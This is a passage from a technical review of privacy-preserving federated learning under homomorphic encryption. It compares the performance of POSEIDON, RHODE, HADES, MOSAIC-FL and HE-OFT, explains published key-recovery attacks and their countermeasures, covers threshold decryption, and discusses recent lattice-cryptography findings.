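POSEIDON thus lost between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points compared with pooled training. Much of this loss came from the polynomials. On the seizure data, replacing the activation functions with polynomials in an unencrypted network accounted for 2.4 of the 3.2 points. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, that training with such approximations converges. They describe this as the first theoretical result of its kind.

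The benefit over training alone varied more. With ten parties, it was between 0.5 and 3 points, and a bank in the credit-card example would have gained only 0.6 points. The gains were far larger with 50 parties, because each had only a fiftieth of the data. These results are for random, equal shares of the data. When one of ten parties instead had 90% of the digits, accuracy fell by 6%.

The figure of 1.4 hours for the digits is for a short training run of 1,000 rounds with 100 images each, or fewer than two passes through the 60,000 images. In a longer test, three parties trained a network with twice as many neurons per layer for 15 passes. Accuracy rose to between 92.5% and 96.2%, depending on the activation function, but training took 73 hours. SecureNN and FALCON, two systems that divide the work among three servers, needed about an hour or less for the same task. They require the data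 holders to send out their data in secret-shared form, and at least two of the three servers to be honest.

More data holders don't necessarily slow POSEIDON down, since they compute in parallel. With 20 parties instead of ten, the short run on the digits took less than an hour. But the test network had a delay of only 0.17 milliseconds, which is realistic within a building but too low for hospitals in different cities. For 50 parties, Sav and colleagues extrapolated the training times from the measured times of individual operations, and they simulated the accuracy on both collections of objects without encryption.

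RHODE's tests used a more realistic delay of 20 milliseconds. With ten data holders, a neural network with 32 hidden units and sequences of four steps, one round took 57 seconds. Sav and colleagues estimate from this that 100 rounds, which process 256,000 samples, would take about 1.5 hours.

That may not be enough to train a good model. The accuracy tests on electricity demand used 1,000 rounds and sequences of 10 or 20 steps. At 57 seconds each, 1,000 rounds would take 16 hours. If the time grows in proportion to sequence length, as it did in the scaling tests, the total would be around 40 to 80 hours.

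The accuracy tests also ran without encryption, to save time, but used RHODE's polynomials and limited precision. The results were close to those of ordinary federated learning. On breast cancer samples split evenly among ten holders, RHODE reached 92.9%, compared with 93.6% for ordinary federated learning and 88.8% for holders training alone. Its forecasts of electricity demand were much better than those of companies training alone, but training together did not improve inflation forecasts when the data was evenly divided.

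The training times also exclude the work of choosing settings such as the learning rate. POSEIDON chose them by trying many combinations on unencrypted data, but a real federation can't pool its data for this purpose. The paper suggests choosing the settings from securely computed statistics instead. If those settings work poorly, the data holders have to repeat the encrypted training.

Prediction takes much less time than training. POSEIDON needed 0.38 seconds to classify a digit and could classify 864,000 an hour by processing many at once. RHODE made about 14 predictions a second with the network described above.

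### Absent holders and active attackers

Every refresh and key switch needs a contribution from every data holder, so one missing hospital stops training and predictions. Sav and colleagues consider constant availability realistic for organisations. That is plausible for a training run of a few hours, but every hospital must also remain available for predictions as long as the encrypted model is in use. If one leaves the federation or loses its key, the others can no longer use or decrypt the model.

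POSEIDON could continue training without a missing holder's gradient. In a preliminary test, accuracy fell by 1% to 4% when each gradient had a 40% to 80% chance of not arriving. Skipping the gradient doesn't help if the holder's key share is missing too. One computer could do the refreshing alone, but that would require larger ciphertexts and more computation. Sav and colleagues also propose a $t$-of-$N$ scheme, which *HE-OFT* (2026) adopts, but it tolerates only $t-1$ colluders instead of $N-1$.

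Neither threat model covers active attackers. The proposed remedy is for each holder to prove that it computed correctly without revealing its data, but Sav and colleagues expect this to add high overhead. Helen already protected against active attackers, but only for linear models.

Keeping everything encrypted can make some attacks harder to stop. A data holder might train on false records to spoil the model. The usual defences look for suspicious gradients, which nobody can do when the gradients are encrypted. Sav and colleagues acknowledge this and call eliminating such attacks an open problem.

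The passive assumption also matters during prediction. A collective key switch works on any ciphertext, whether it contains a prediction, the whole model or one hospital's gradient. If four hospitals passed off the fifth's encrypted gradient as a prediction, the fifth couldn't tell from the ciphertext and would help them decrypt it. A passive coalition wouldn't do this because it follows the protocol, but a real federation would need some way to check what its members are decrypting.

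### Attacks through predictions, and a model nobody can inspect

The threat models of both systems also exclude attacks that rely on correctly computed predictions. Such an attack is simple against a linear model, such as the weighted sum from the earlier example, with weights of 0.4 and 0.1 and a bias of 0.2. If that model is encrypted, a querier who submits (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) still receives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The first answer is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights. Attacking a neural network this way takes far more queries, but its predictions can still reveal something about the model or its training data.

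Sav and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries and adding noise to the predictions for differential privacy. For continuous forecasts, RHODE could also feed encrypted predictions back into the model and decrypt only a broad trend. Neither paper tests these measures, which would supplement the systems' own protection.

Yıldırım and colleagues object that privacy loss accumulates with each noisy prediction. Under the basic composition rule for differential privacy, 100 predictions with a privacy loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of up to 10. A federation must therefore limit the number of predictions or add more noise to each.

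They also object that nobody can inspect an encrypted model during training, so the holders don't know when to stop or whether one hospital's poor data are damaging the result. The POSEIDON paper suggests a partial solution, in which each holder sets some records aside, computes the model's error on them under encryption, and helps to decrypt only the average error. Sav and colleagues expect this average to leak negligible information if there are enough records. The holders could use it to tell when the model has stopped improving, but not whose data are damaging it.

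Yıldırım and colleagues instead add noise to a copy of the model and decrypt it, while training continues with the encrypted original. They also add noise to the finished model and decrypt it, after which people can query it without limit. Their main threat model allows all but one of the data holders to collude, provided the server, which adds the noise, does not collude with them.

### Small networks and partial encryption

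The networks in these experiments are small. The handwritten-digit network has about 55,000 weights, and the RHODE network in the 1.5-hour estimate has only about 1,200. A MELLODDY trunk could have 192 million weights. Sav and colleagues left larger and more complicated designs to future work. They estimate that two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, would make each holder's computation three to four times slower.

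Although Sav led the work on POSEIDON, *HADES* (Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav, 2026) describes it as impractical because training takes hours to days. Whether it is impractical depends on the application. Waiting a week would hardly matter to a drug company in a project with one training run a year, but it would matter more to a bank that updates its fraud model every day. *HADES* credits a later system, Hercules, with reducing the overhead of fully encrypted training.

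HADES saves time by encrypting only part of the model. It first transforms the data into new features and ranks them by how much of the variation between records each one captures. One network trains on the highest-ranked features under full encryption. A second trains on the rest without encryption, and its output helps train the encrypted network. Kaynak and colleagues expect the running time to fall in proportion to the share of parameters left unencrypted.

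They tested the protection with a gradient inversion attack on ten clients' image data, using one image per batch to give the attacker the best chance. The scores for the reconstructed images run up to 1 for a perfect copy:

| Features encrypted | Digits: reconstruction | Digits: accuracy | House numbers: reconstruction | House numbers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 92.6% | 0.53 | 59.8% |
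| 64 | 0.26 | 94.5% | 0.22 | 72.0% |
| 256 | 0.11 | 94.7% | 0.04 | 71.5% |

The digit images have 784 features and the house-number images 3,072, so encrypting a modest share was enough to make them hard to recognise. HADES tolerates collusion among up to $N-1$ parties, but it protects only the selected features, and everyone can read the gradients for the rest. Leaving some features readable may be harmless in an image, but in a hospital's table one of them could be a diagnosis, so the data holders must know in advance which features are sensitive.

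*Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) describes a similar compromise, in which the participants choose which network layers to encrypt. The server averages those layers under encryption and the others in plaintext.

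## Key leaks through partial decryption, and a 2026 protocol that avoids them

Splitting the key among the data holders protects it only if their partial decryptions don't reveal it. In the POSEIDON example, anyone who saw the ciphertext (14, 21) and hospital C's partial decryption, 1, could undo the multiplication by 21 and get C's key, 81. Real schemes add small random errors to prevent this. Between 2021 and 2024, cryptographers showed that small errors are not enough, because the decrypted result can also reveal the key.

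### What a decrypted result reveals

Suppose the key is 38, arithmetic again wraps around at 100, and the scheme stores messages as multiples of 10, leaving the last digit for the random error that hides the key. A ciphertext of the message 2 could then be (57, 7), where 57 is −7 × 38 + 20 + 3 after wrapping around and 3 is the error. Decryption computes 57 + 7 × 38, which wraps around to 23.

An exact scheme such as BFV rounds 23 to the nearest multiple of 10 and outputs 2. CKKS, the approximate scheme behind POSEIDON and RHODE, skips the rounding and outputs 2.3. An attacker who knows that the true answer is 2 can then tell that the error was 3. Subtracting 20 and 3 from 57 leaves 34, which must equal −7 times the key, so the key must be 38.

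Without the decrypted result, the attacker would have to guess the error. That is easy for one small number, but a real ciphertext has thousands of coefficients, each with its own error. If $s$ is the key, $m$ the message, $\Delta$ the scaling factor (10 in the example) and $e$ the error, a ciphertext $(c_0, c_1)$ satisfies

$$c_1 s = \Delta m + e - c_0 .$$

Once $e$ is known, this is a set of ordinary linear equations with the key as the solution.

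Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, used decrypted results to attack the main open-source implementations of CKKS. They had the libraries compute averages, variances and two other functions common in machine learning, and recovered the complete key within seconds. The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, and the scheme had a valid security proof, but the proof used a definition of security that did not cover attackers who see decrypted results.

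That definition is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. An attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one and has to say which message was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than guessing.

Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter test, IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption. The attacker submits several pairs of messages, and a challenger tosses a coin once to decide whether to encrypt the left or the right message of every pair. The attacker may request computations on the ciphertexts and see a result decrypted if the left and right messages lead to the same answer. For example, if it submits the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 2), it may see the sum, because the left messages and the right messages both add up to 6. The attacker must then say whether the left or the right messages were encrypted.

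In a secure scheme, seeing the 6 doesn't help the attacker, but in CKKS the 6 comes with an error that reveals the key, so the attacker can decrypt everything else. The attacker is still passive, because it sees only honestly produced ciphertexts and their results.

Li and Micciancio give the example of hospitals that upload encrypted records to a cloud service. An investigator who receives one legitimate statistic could use it to find the key and expose every hospital's records. *Making CKKS More Secure*, from the makers of the OpenFHE encryption library, describes the same danger in joint training, where a data owner who receives the decrypted model may be able to read the other owners' data.

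### Exact schemes and split keys

Li and Micciancio believed that exact schemes were safe because rounding removes the error. *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Cheon, Choe and colleagues, 2024) showed that this holds only if decryption practically never fails. To save time and space, most fast implementations accept a small chance that the error grows too large and rounding gives a wrong answer, and an attacker can learn from those failures.

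Cheon and colleagues' attack on BFV starts with an encryption of 0 and repeatedly adds the ciphertext to itself. Suppose messages are encoded as multiples of 8 and the error is 3. Three doublings turn the error into 24, which is 3 × 8, so the ciphertext decrypts to 3 instead of 0. This reveals the original error, from which the attacker can compute the key. The attack broke the default BFV settings of the OpenFHE library with 44 doublings. Those settings were based on independent errors, which partly cancel when added and so grow much more slowly.

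For CGGI, another exact scheme, the researchers needed 256 decryption failures to recover the key. They simulated these failures because, with one library's default settings, a single processor thread would take about 300 years to produce one.

They also showed that any such attack on an ordinary scheme also works against a version of that scheme with a split key. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues credit Checri, Sirdey and colleagues with similar attacks from the same year.

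The doubling attack threatens a federation less if its members follow the protocol. A passive aggregator only adds up each round's updates, so it would never double a ciphertext 44 times and ask the data holders to decrypt the result. The attack on CKKS requires no such deviation because an ordinary average is enough.

### Why the data holders are the natural attackers

IND-CPA describes well the situation where a company rents a cloud server to compute on its encrypted data, because the server sees the ciphertexts and only the company sees the results. In a federation that decrypts the average every round, the data holders see it because they need it for training. They also know their own updates and may see everyone's partial decryptions. If the aggregator colludes with them, or if the messages travel over a public channel, they also have all the ciphertexts.

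If the joint key leaked, such a coalition could read every update separately, including those from past rounds, as in BatchCrypt. A scheme with a threshold of $N-1$ under IND-CPA might therefore fail against the aggregator colluding with a single data holder.

An aggregator can threaten confidentiality without colluding with anyone. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues warn that when the data holders share one CKKS key, sending the aggregator the decrypted result may leak that key. A federation that wants to give the aggregator only the finished model could therefore expose every update used to build it.

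Systems that keep the model encrypted during training release fewer results, but every prediction that a querier receives is one.

### Smudging noise and its cost

The standard fix is for each data holder to add a large random number, called smudging noise, to its partial decryption to hide the much smaller, revealing error. If the original error is 3 and the added noise ranges over billions, the total looks almost the same as it would if the error were 2. According to Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024), Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell proved in 2022 that enough noise makes CKKS secure in the new sense.

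The noise has to be large because an attacker may see many results. If the data holders decrypt the same ciphertext repeatedly with fresh noise, the attacker can average the results until the noise fades and the original error remains. Averaging four results halves the noise, so the noise added to each result has to be twice as large to give the same protection.

The software for *HE-OFT* adds too little noise, only eight times that of a fresh ciphertext, which is the value its encryption library uses in the library's tests. With ten data holders taking part in decryption, the key-recovery attack would succeed after about 500,000 repetitions of a query. The proposed remedy is to choose the noise for a fixed number of decryptions and replace the key after that many.

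A common recommendation for split keys is noise $2^{64}$ times as large as the ciphertext's own error, which adds about 64 bits to every encrypted number. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues say this can easily double the data sent. The noise is also too large for a processor's usual number format, which slows the computation and complicates the software.

Rounding removes the noise from a BFV result if there is enough room for it, but in CKKS the noise stays in the result, so the data holders must either accept less precision or scale their numbers up further. In one test, keeping 20 bits of precision required a scaling factor of 118 bits. *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Nürnberger, 2024) describes an alternative that rounds off the affected bits, so that CKKS behaves like an exact scheme.

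### Cancelling the noise

In September 2026, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues proposed a protocol that removes the revealing error instead of hiding it. The error can't be removed with the usual joint public key, because that key contains errors from every data holder and nobody knows their total. The new protocol has no public key. Each data holder encrypts with its own secret key, so it knows the error it used and can subtract it later.

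Before training, the data holders also give each other random numbers that leave everyone with a share, and all the shares add up to zero. For a plain sum, a round then works like this:

1. The data holders derive the same public random value $a$ from a common seed.
2. Data holder $i$, with update $w_i$, secret key $s_i$ and zero share $r_i$, picks a small error $e_i$ and sends the aggregator
$$b_i = -a(s_i + r_i) + e_i + \Delta w_i .$$
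3. The aggregator adds up the $b_i$, and the zero shares cancel.
4. Each data holder picks a fresh small error $\tilde e_i$ and computes its partial decryption
$$h_i = a s_i - e_i + \tilde e_i .$$
5. One data holder collects these and adds them to the aggregator's total, which leaves
$$\Delta \sum_i w_i + \sum_i \tilde e_i .$$

The old errors are gone, and the new ones have nothing to do with the ciphertexts. In a toy version, arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, $a$ is 7 and $\Delta$ is 10:

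| Hospital | Update | Key | Zero share | Old error | Number sent | New error | Partial decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 300 | 2 | 838 | 1 | 83 |
| B | 4 | 45 | 250 | −1 | 974 | −2 | 314 |
| C | 6 | 81 | 450 | 1 | 344 | 2 | 568 |

The numbers sent add up to 156 after wrapping around, and the partial decryptions add up to 965. Adding these two totals and wrapping around again gives 121, which is 10 times the correct sum of 12, plus a new error of 1.

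Without the zero shares, A would have sent 938, and adding A's partial decryption of 83 would give 21, which reveals its update of 2. With them, the same addition gives 921, which is useless to anyone who doesn't know A's share. If A colludes with the aggregator, the two can work out that B's and C's shares add up to 700, but not what each share is. They learn only the sum of B's and C's updates, as with MELLODDY's masks.

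As with those masks, the data holders also need a new value of $a$ for every ciphertext, and all of them must take part in every round. The protocol can only compute sums and averages, so it can't replace the encryption in POSEIDON, which also has to multiply.

### What the proof covers

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove input privacy against a passive, static adversary that controls the aggregator and up to $N-1$ of the $N$ data holders. Because the data holders receive the average, the useful limit is still $N-2$ colluding data holders.

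The proof assumes that the data holders exchange the zero shares with each other over private, authenticated channels. The partial decryptions would let the aggregator read the average, so it may collect them only in rounds whose result it is allowed to see.

The remaining assumption is that the ring learning with errors problem is hard. The proof replaces the honest data holders' messages with random ones, step by step, and shows that anyone who could detect a replacement could solve that problem. An adversary's advantage over guessing is at most $6N$ times the number of ciphertexts per data holder, times the advantage in a single instance of the problem. With $N = 32$ data holders and 8,000 ciphertexts each, the factor is about 1.5 million. If the advantage in one instance were $2^{-128}$, the bound for the whole round would be about $2^{-107}$.

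### Sizes and times

The protocol saves space in two ways. An ordinary ciphertext has two parts, but everyone can compute the second part, $a$, from the seed, so only the first has to be sent. Each number also needs far fewer bits because there is no smudging noise. Ciphertexts in the usual split-key scheme are 13 to 16 times larger at very low precision, about 8 times larger at moderate precision and 3.3 times larger at very high precision, according to Morona-Mínguez and colleagues' formula.

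They also timed both approaches with 32 data holders and updates of about 16.4 million random numbers. The totals cover one data holder's encryption and decryption work and the aggregator's addition:

| Step | New, BFV | New, CKKS | Split key, BFV | Split key, CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 2.6 s | 2.5 s | 6.5 s | 12.6 s |
| Aggregation | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 2.4 s | 3.1 s |
| Decryption | 2.1 s | 2.3 s | 28.8 s | 37.3 s |
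| Total | 6.1 s | 6.4 s | 37.7 s | 53.0 s |

The new protocol was thus six to eight times as fast. The settings in this test imply an encrypted update of about 86 megabytes, compared with 492 megabytes for the split-key scheme and 66 megabytes for unencrypted 32-bit numbers. Preparing the keys and zero shares took longer than key generation in the split-key scheme, but only about 15 milliseconds, or less than a second with 512 data holders.

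The advantage shrinks at high precision. With 80 bits, the CKKS version took 17 seconds, mostly because its numbers no longer fitted the processor's usual format. Few federations would need 80 bits, since BatchCrypt trained its models well with 16-bit values.

These are computing times on one machine, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues leave tests in a complete training system to future work. They also compare their protocol only with split-key encryption. MELLODDY and DHSA reached the same useful threshold with masks, which need no smudging noise either, so a federation that only needs to add updates has more than one way to avoid the problem.

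### The lattice assumption in December 2026

Ring learning with errors is the problem of finding a key $s$ from pairs $(a, -as + e)$ when the small errors $e$ are unknown. It belongs to lattice cryptography, which is also the basis of new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. BFV, CKKS and the September 2026 protocol all depend on it.

Some of the theoretical support for it is disputed. A well-known proof shows that the problem is hard if certain problems on ideal lattices, which are highly structured, are hard in the worst case. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argues that researchers have found such serious weaknesses in ideal-lattice problems that no expert would now recommend relying on them. This makes the proof a weaker reason for confidence, but it isn't an attack on the encryption.

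AI systems have since found new attacks on lattice cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one from July that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that HAWK depends on a different problem, module lattice isomorphism. The attack therefore doesn't apply to the encryption discussed here.

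A result that Anthropic published on 30 November is more relevant. An internal version of its Claude model found a quantum algorithm for several lattice problems, including some versions of ring learning with errors. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers.

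The quantum attack is far from practical. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports the panel's estimate that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations even against the lowest security levels of the new standards. That figure doesn't transfer directly to homomorphic encryption, which uses longer polynomials and larger numbers. The panel expects the attack to improve and leaves open whether it will ever threaten practical systems.

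On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards. This assurance doesn't cover the Paillier encryption used in BatchCrypt, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

None of these results gives a passive coalition a practical way to read the updates in the September 2026 protocol. But an aggregator can store ciphertexts for decades, and medical records may still be sensitive after that long. The panel recommends building systems whose encryption scheme is easy to replace. Replacing it would protect future training rounds but not ciphertexts that someone has already copied.

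## MOSAIC-FL and HE-OFT: letting a subset of data holders decrypt

POSEIDON and RHODE stop working when a single data holder is absent. A $t$-of-$N$ scheme avoids this by letting any $t$ of the $N$ data holders decrypt, but $t$ colluding data holders can therefore decrypt anything. MOSAIC-FL and HE-OFT, two systems from 2026, use the same $t$-of-$N$ scheme, but only HE-OFT claims any protection against collusion.

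### Hiding a key in a line

Shamir secret sharing builds on the fact that two points determine a straight line. If a secret number is the line's value at $x = 0$, and each person knows a different point elsewhere on the line, any two people can work out the secret together, but no one can do it alone.

Nobody needs to know the whole line. Suppose hospitals A, B and C again have the secret keys 12, 45 and 81. Arithmetic now wraps around at 101 because the method uses division, which works reliably only if the wrap-around number is prime. The joint key, which nobody computes, is 12 + 45 + 81 = 138, or 37 after wrapping around.

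Each hospital draws a line that starts at its own key and has a random slope. It then privately tells each hospital the height of the line at that hospital's position, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C.

| Line drawn by | Line | Height given to A | Height given to B | Height given to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 + 30x | 42 | 72 | 1 |
| B | 45 + 10x | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| C | 81 + 5x | 86 | 91 | 96 |
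| Total | 37 + 45x | 82 | 26 | 71 |

Each hospital adds up its column and keeps the total as its new key share. The three totals lie on a line that starts at the joint key. A and B could compute the key as 2 × 82 − 26 = 138, which wraps around to 37. A can't find it alone, because every possible key lies on some line through A's point.

In practice A and B don't compute the key either. A uses 2 × 82 and B uses −26 to make their partial decryptions, which then add up just as those of all three hospitals would have done. The factors depend on who takes part. A multiplies its share by 2 when it decrypts with B, but by 52 when it decrypts with C. For a decrypting group $T$ in which holder $j$ has the share $\tilde s_j$, the joint key is

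$$s = \sum_{j \in T} \lambda_j \tilde s_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \prod_{k \in T,\ k \neq j} \frac{k}{k-j} .$$

For a larger $t$, the holders use polynomials of degree at most $t-1$ instead of lines. Any $t$ points determine such a polynomial, but $t-1$ points are consistent with every possible value at $x=0$.

### Colluders and absences

A coalition of $t-1$ data holders can't decrypt, and decryption still works if $N-t$ data holders are absent. These two numbers always add up to $N-1$:

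$$(t-1) + (N-t) = N-1 .$$

Each absence that a federation wants to survive therefore lowers its collusion threshold by one. With ten data holders, the choices include:

| $t$ | Colluders who can't decrypt | Absences tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

The coalition may also include the aggregator, which has all the ciphertexts. If $t$ data holders collude with the aggregator, they can read every update separately, as in BatchCrypt. The limit of nine colluders in the last row is meaningful only if the average stays encrypted; otherwise the useful limit is eight.

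A hospital that disappears after sending its update causes no trouble, because the update is already in the encrypted sum. MELLODDY's masks would have left a remainder in the total. Some mask-based protocols can handle such absences, but they tolerate fewer colluding and absent members combined. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* requires that colluding and absent members make up less than a third of the group that helps to remove the masks. With ten members, the two numbers can add up to only three instead of nine.

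### Choosing t by probability

If each data holder behaves independently of the others, the binomial formula shows how likely each kind of failure is. When each of $N$ holders does something with probability $p$, the chance that at least $m$ of them do it is

$$\sum_{k=m}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k} .$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten holders has a 10% chance of joining a coalition at some point during the project and a 5% chance of being offline at any given decryption. A coalition can decrypt if at least $t$ holders join it ($m = t$), and decryption fails if more than $N-t$ are offline ($m = N-t+1$).

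| $t$ | A coalition can decrypt | Too few holders are online |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3% | 1 in 12 million |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 40% |

On these figures, $t = 6$ is the obvious choice. With $t = 10$, the federation would have to wait at two in every five decryptions, and with $t = 4$, the risk of collusion would be almost 90 times as high as with $t = 6$.

But data holders in one federation are rarely independent. They usually run the same training software, so one flaw could expose all their key shares at once. If there is a 1% chance of that, the risk that someone can decrypt rises to 2.3% for $t = 4$ and to 1.0% for both $t = 6$ and $t = 10$, so raising $t$ beyond six barely reduces the risk.

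Other connections affect only some of the holders. If six of the ten rent computers from the same cloud company, an outage there leaves four online, too few to decrypt with $t = 6$. An intruder at that company might obtain six key shares, which would be enough to decrypt. If four hospitals have the same owner, the owner could tell them to pool their shares and, with $t = 4$, read everything. A federation would do better to count groups of holders that could fail together than to count individual holders.

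### Assuming that 80% of the parties are honest

FLUTE, an EU-funded project on prostate cancer, considers a dependence of this kind. Its platform may use secure enclaves, areas of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. A dishonest chip maker could then threaten many participants at once. HL7 Europe's *Requirements Federated Learning and mUlti-party computation Techniques for prostatE cancer*, an early statement of the project's needs, suggests combining chips from several manufacturers, so that the protection fails only if every manufacturer is malicious. Data holders could spread their key shares across different cloud companies and software for the same reason.

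FLUTE builds on TRUMPET, a platform for research at European cancer hospitals. TRUMPET offers a choice of threat models. In one, all parties follow the protocol and none collude. In another, at least 80% of the parties, counting the data holders and the aggregator, are honest. HL7 Europe gives no reason for choosing 80%.

The number of dishonest parties the 80% figure allows depends on the size of the federation. With ten hospitals and an aggregator, at most two of the 11 parties may be dishonest. These could be two hospitals, or one hospital and the aggregator. A scheme with $t = 3$ would keep such a pair from decrypting and allow seven absences. With three hospitals and an aggregator, 80% of four parties is 3.2, so all four must be honest. The option therefore offers no protection against collusion in federations this small.

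Pedrouzo-Ulloa, Ramon and colleagues, in *Introducing the TRUMPET project*, do give a reason for trusting the participants in general, which is that they are a small number of large, known organisations that can be held liable if they deviate from the protocol. They also acknowledge that parties don't always follow the protocol in practice, and plan to protect against some that don't. Liability is a weaker safeguard against passive collusion, because two hospitals that later pool what they saw haven't deviated from the protocol. The contract would have to forbid this separately.

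FLUTE also allows a federation to count honest data instead of honest parties. If one honest hospital had 85% of the records, a requirement that 80% of the data be honest would be met even if the nine other hospitals colluded. But those nine could decrypt everything in a scheme with $t = 6$, so an assumption about data can't replace one about the holders of key shares. HL7 Europe adds a complication for data hubs, which collect records from several organisations and take part as one data holder. An organisation that supplies a hub might collude with other parties, even if the hub is honest.

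### MOSAIC-FL: a threshold for absences

Largillier, Paygambar and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics*, use a $t$-of-$N$ scheme mainly so that training can continue when data holders drop out. Their system, from July 2026, runs each round like this:

1. The data holders generate their keys, combine their public values into a joint public key and exchange points on their polynomials.
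2. The server picks some of the data holders at random. These train on their own data and encrypt the resulting weights with the public key.
3. The server averages the weights under encryption and sends the result to the data holders.
4. At least $t$ data holders exchange partial decryptions, which lets them read the new global model.

The decrypting group can be fixed for the whole project, or it can consist of the first $t$ holders that report ready in each round. The data holders derive the starting weights from a shared random seed, so the server doesn't see those either. (The paper's introduction has the server decrypting the result, but in the detailed protocol the partial decryptions go only to data holders.)

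The data holders generate new keys every round to defend against a key-recovery attack. *On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Synchronized Decryptors* (Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, January 2026) showed that attackers can efficiently recover keys from the main schemes in which the decrypting group is known in advance, including the one in MOSAIC-FL. According to Largillier and colleagues, the attacker combines partial decryptions that different groups made with the same key so that the smudging noise cancels. In the example with three hospitals, A's partial decryptions with B and with C contain different multiples of the same secret share. If the key changes every round, the attacker can't combine partial decryptions from different rounds.

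Renewing the key also limits the damage from a later leak. If the data holders delete their old key shares, a coalition that forms in round 50 can't read stored updates from round 49. But renewal makes the system less tolerant of absences. Every data holder contributes to the joint key, so a hospital can safely go offline only after key generation. If it is still offline when the next round begins, the others must wait or form a smaller federation without it. The group that starts decrypting should also finish, because if a hospital dropped out halfway and another took its place, an attacker could again see partial decryptions from two groups under one key.

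Colin de Verdière and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which each holder hides its partial decryption behind a pseudorandom mask. The masks cancel only if exactly the chosen group takes part, so any other set of holders learns nothing from the partial decryptions.

Largillier and colleagues tested MOSAIC-FL with four data holders and $t = 3$. One model recognised handwritten characters, and the other identified breast cancer subtypes from the activity of about 20,000 genes, using public data from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

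| Task | Weights | Round without encryption | Round with encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 428,000 | 10.6 s | 17.3 s |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 679,000 | 159.2 s | 167.1 s |

Encryption made rounds 64% longer for the character model but only 5% longer for the cancer data, because training on the cancer data took about 70 seconds with or without encryption. Accuracy over 100 rounds was nearly the same in both cases. With 16 data holders and $t = 9$, communication for the character model took 14.2 seconds per round, much of it spent exchanging partial decryptions. All the data holders were simulated on one powerful computer, so hospitals in different cities can expect longer delays.

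In *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2026) recommend split keys to avoid the no-collusion assumption that comes with a shared key. MOSAIC-FL has a split key, but Largillier and colleagues say it is secure only if the participants don't collude.

They don't explain this assumption, and the encryption could in principle support a stronger claim. In the test with four data holders, two of them colluding with the server would have been one key share short of decrypting individual updates. They would have learned only the sum of the other two updates, which they could work out from the average anyway. In the federation of 16, the same would hold for eight colluders. But to claim this, Largillier and colleagues would have to show that the partial decryptions don't leak the key. They mention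 adding smudging noise but don't state how much, and their encrypted numbers are too small to leave room for the $2^{64}$-fold noise that cryptographers commonly recommend. Less noise may be enough when each key lasts only one round, but showing this would require a calculation.

### HE-OFT: a model that nobody decrypts

HE-OFT, from October 2026, is for organisations that want to adapt a large public model to their own task without giving anyone the adapted model. Sinem Sav, who led the work on POSEIDON, is one of its three developers. Training such a model under encryption would be impractical, so each data holder trains alone, without encryption, and uploads its contribution once.

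The public model, or backbone, turns a text or an image into a list of 768 numbers called features. Each data holder trains two small additions to it, an adapter and a head. The adapter adjusts the backbone to the holder's own data and never leaves the holder. The head is a final layer that turns the features into a score for each possible answer. Each holder encrypts the changes that training made to its head and sends them to the server.

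The server combines these changes separately for each answer. Suppose the answers are diagnoses. For one of them, hospital A has 30 cases and its training raised a certain weight by 0.4, hospital B has ten cases and raised it by 0.8, and hospital C has no cases. The shared weight rises by

$$\frac{30 \times 0.4 + 10 \times 0.8}{40} = 0.5 .$$

The server does this calculation under encryption and never decrypts the resulting shared head. It keeps even the total of 40 cases encrypted, because A and B could subtract their 30 and 10 cases from it and learn that C had never seen the diagnosis.

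To use the model, a data holder computes the features of its query, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server applies the encrypted head and finds the highest-scoring answer, still under encryption. Then $t$ data holders jointly re-encrypt that answer so that only the querier can read it. These data holders can see who is querying, and therefore how often, but not the query or the answer.

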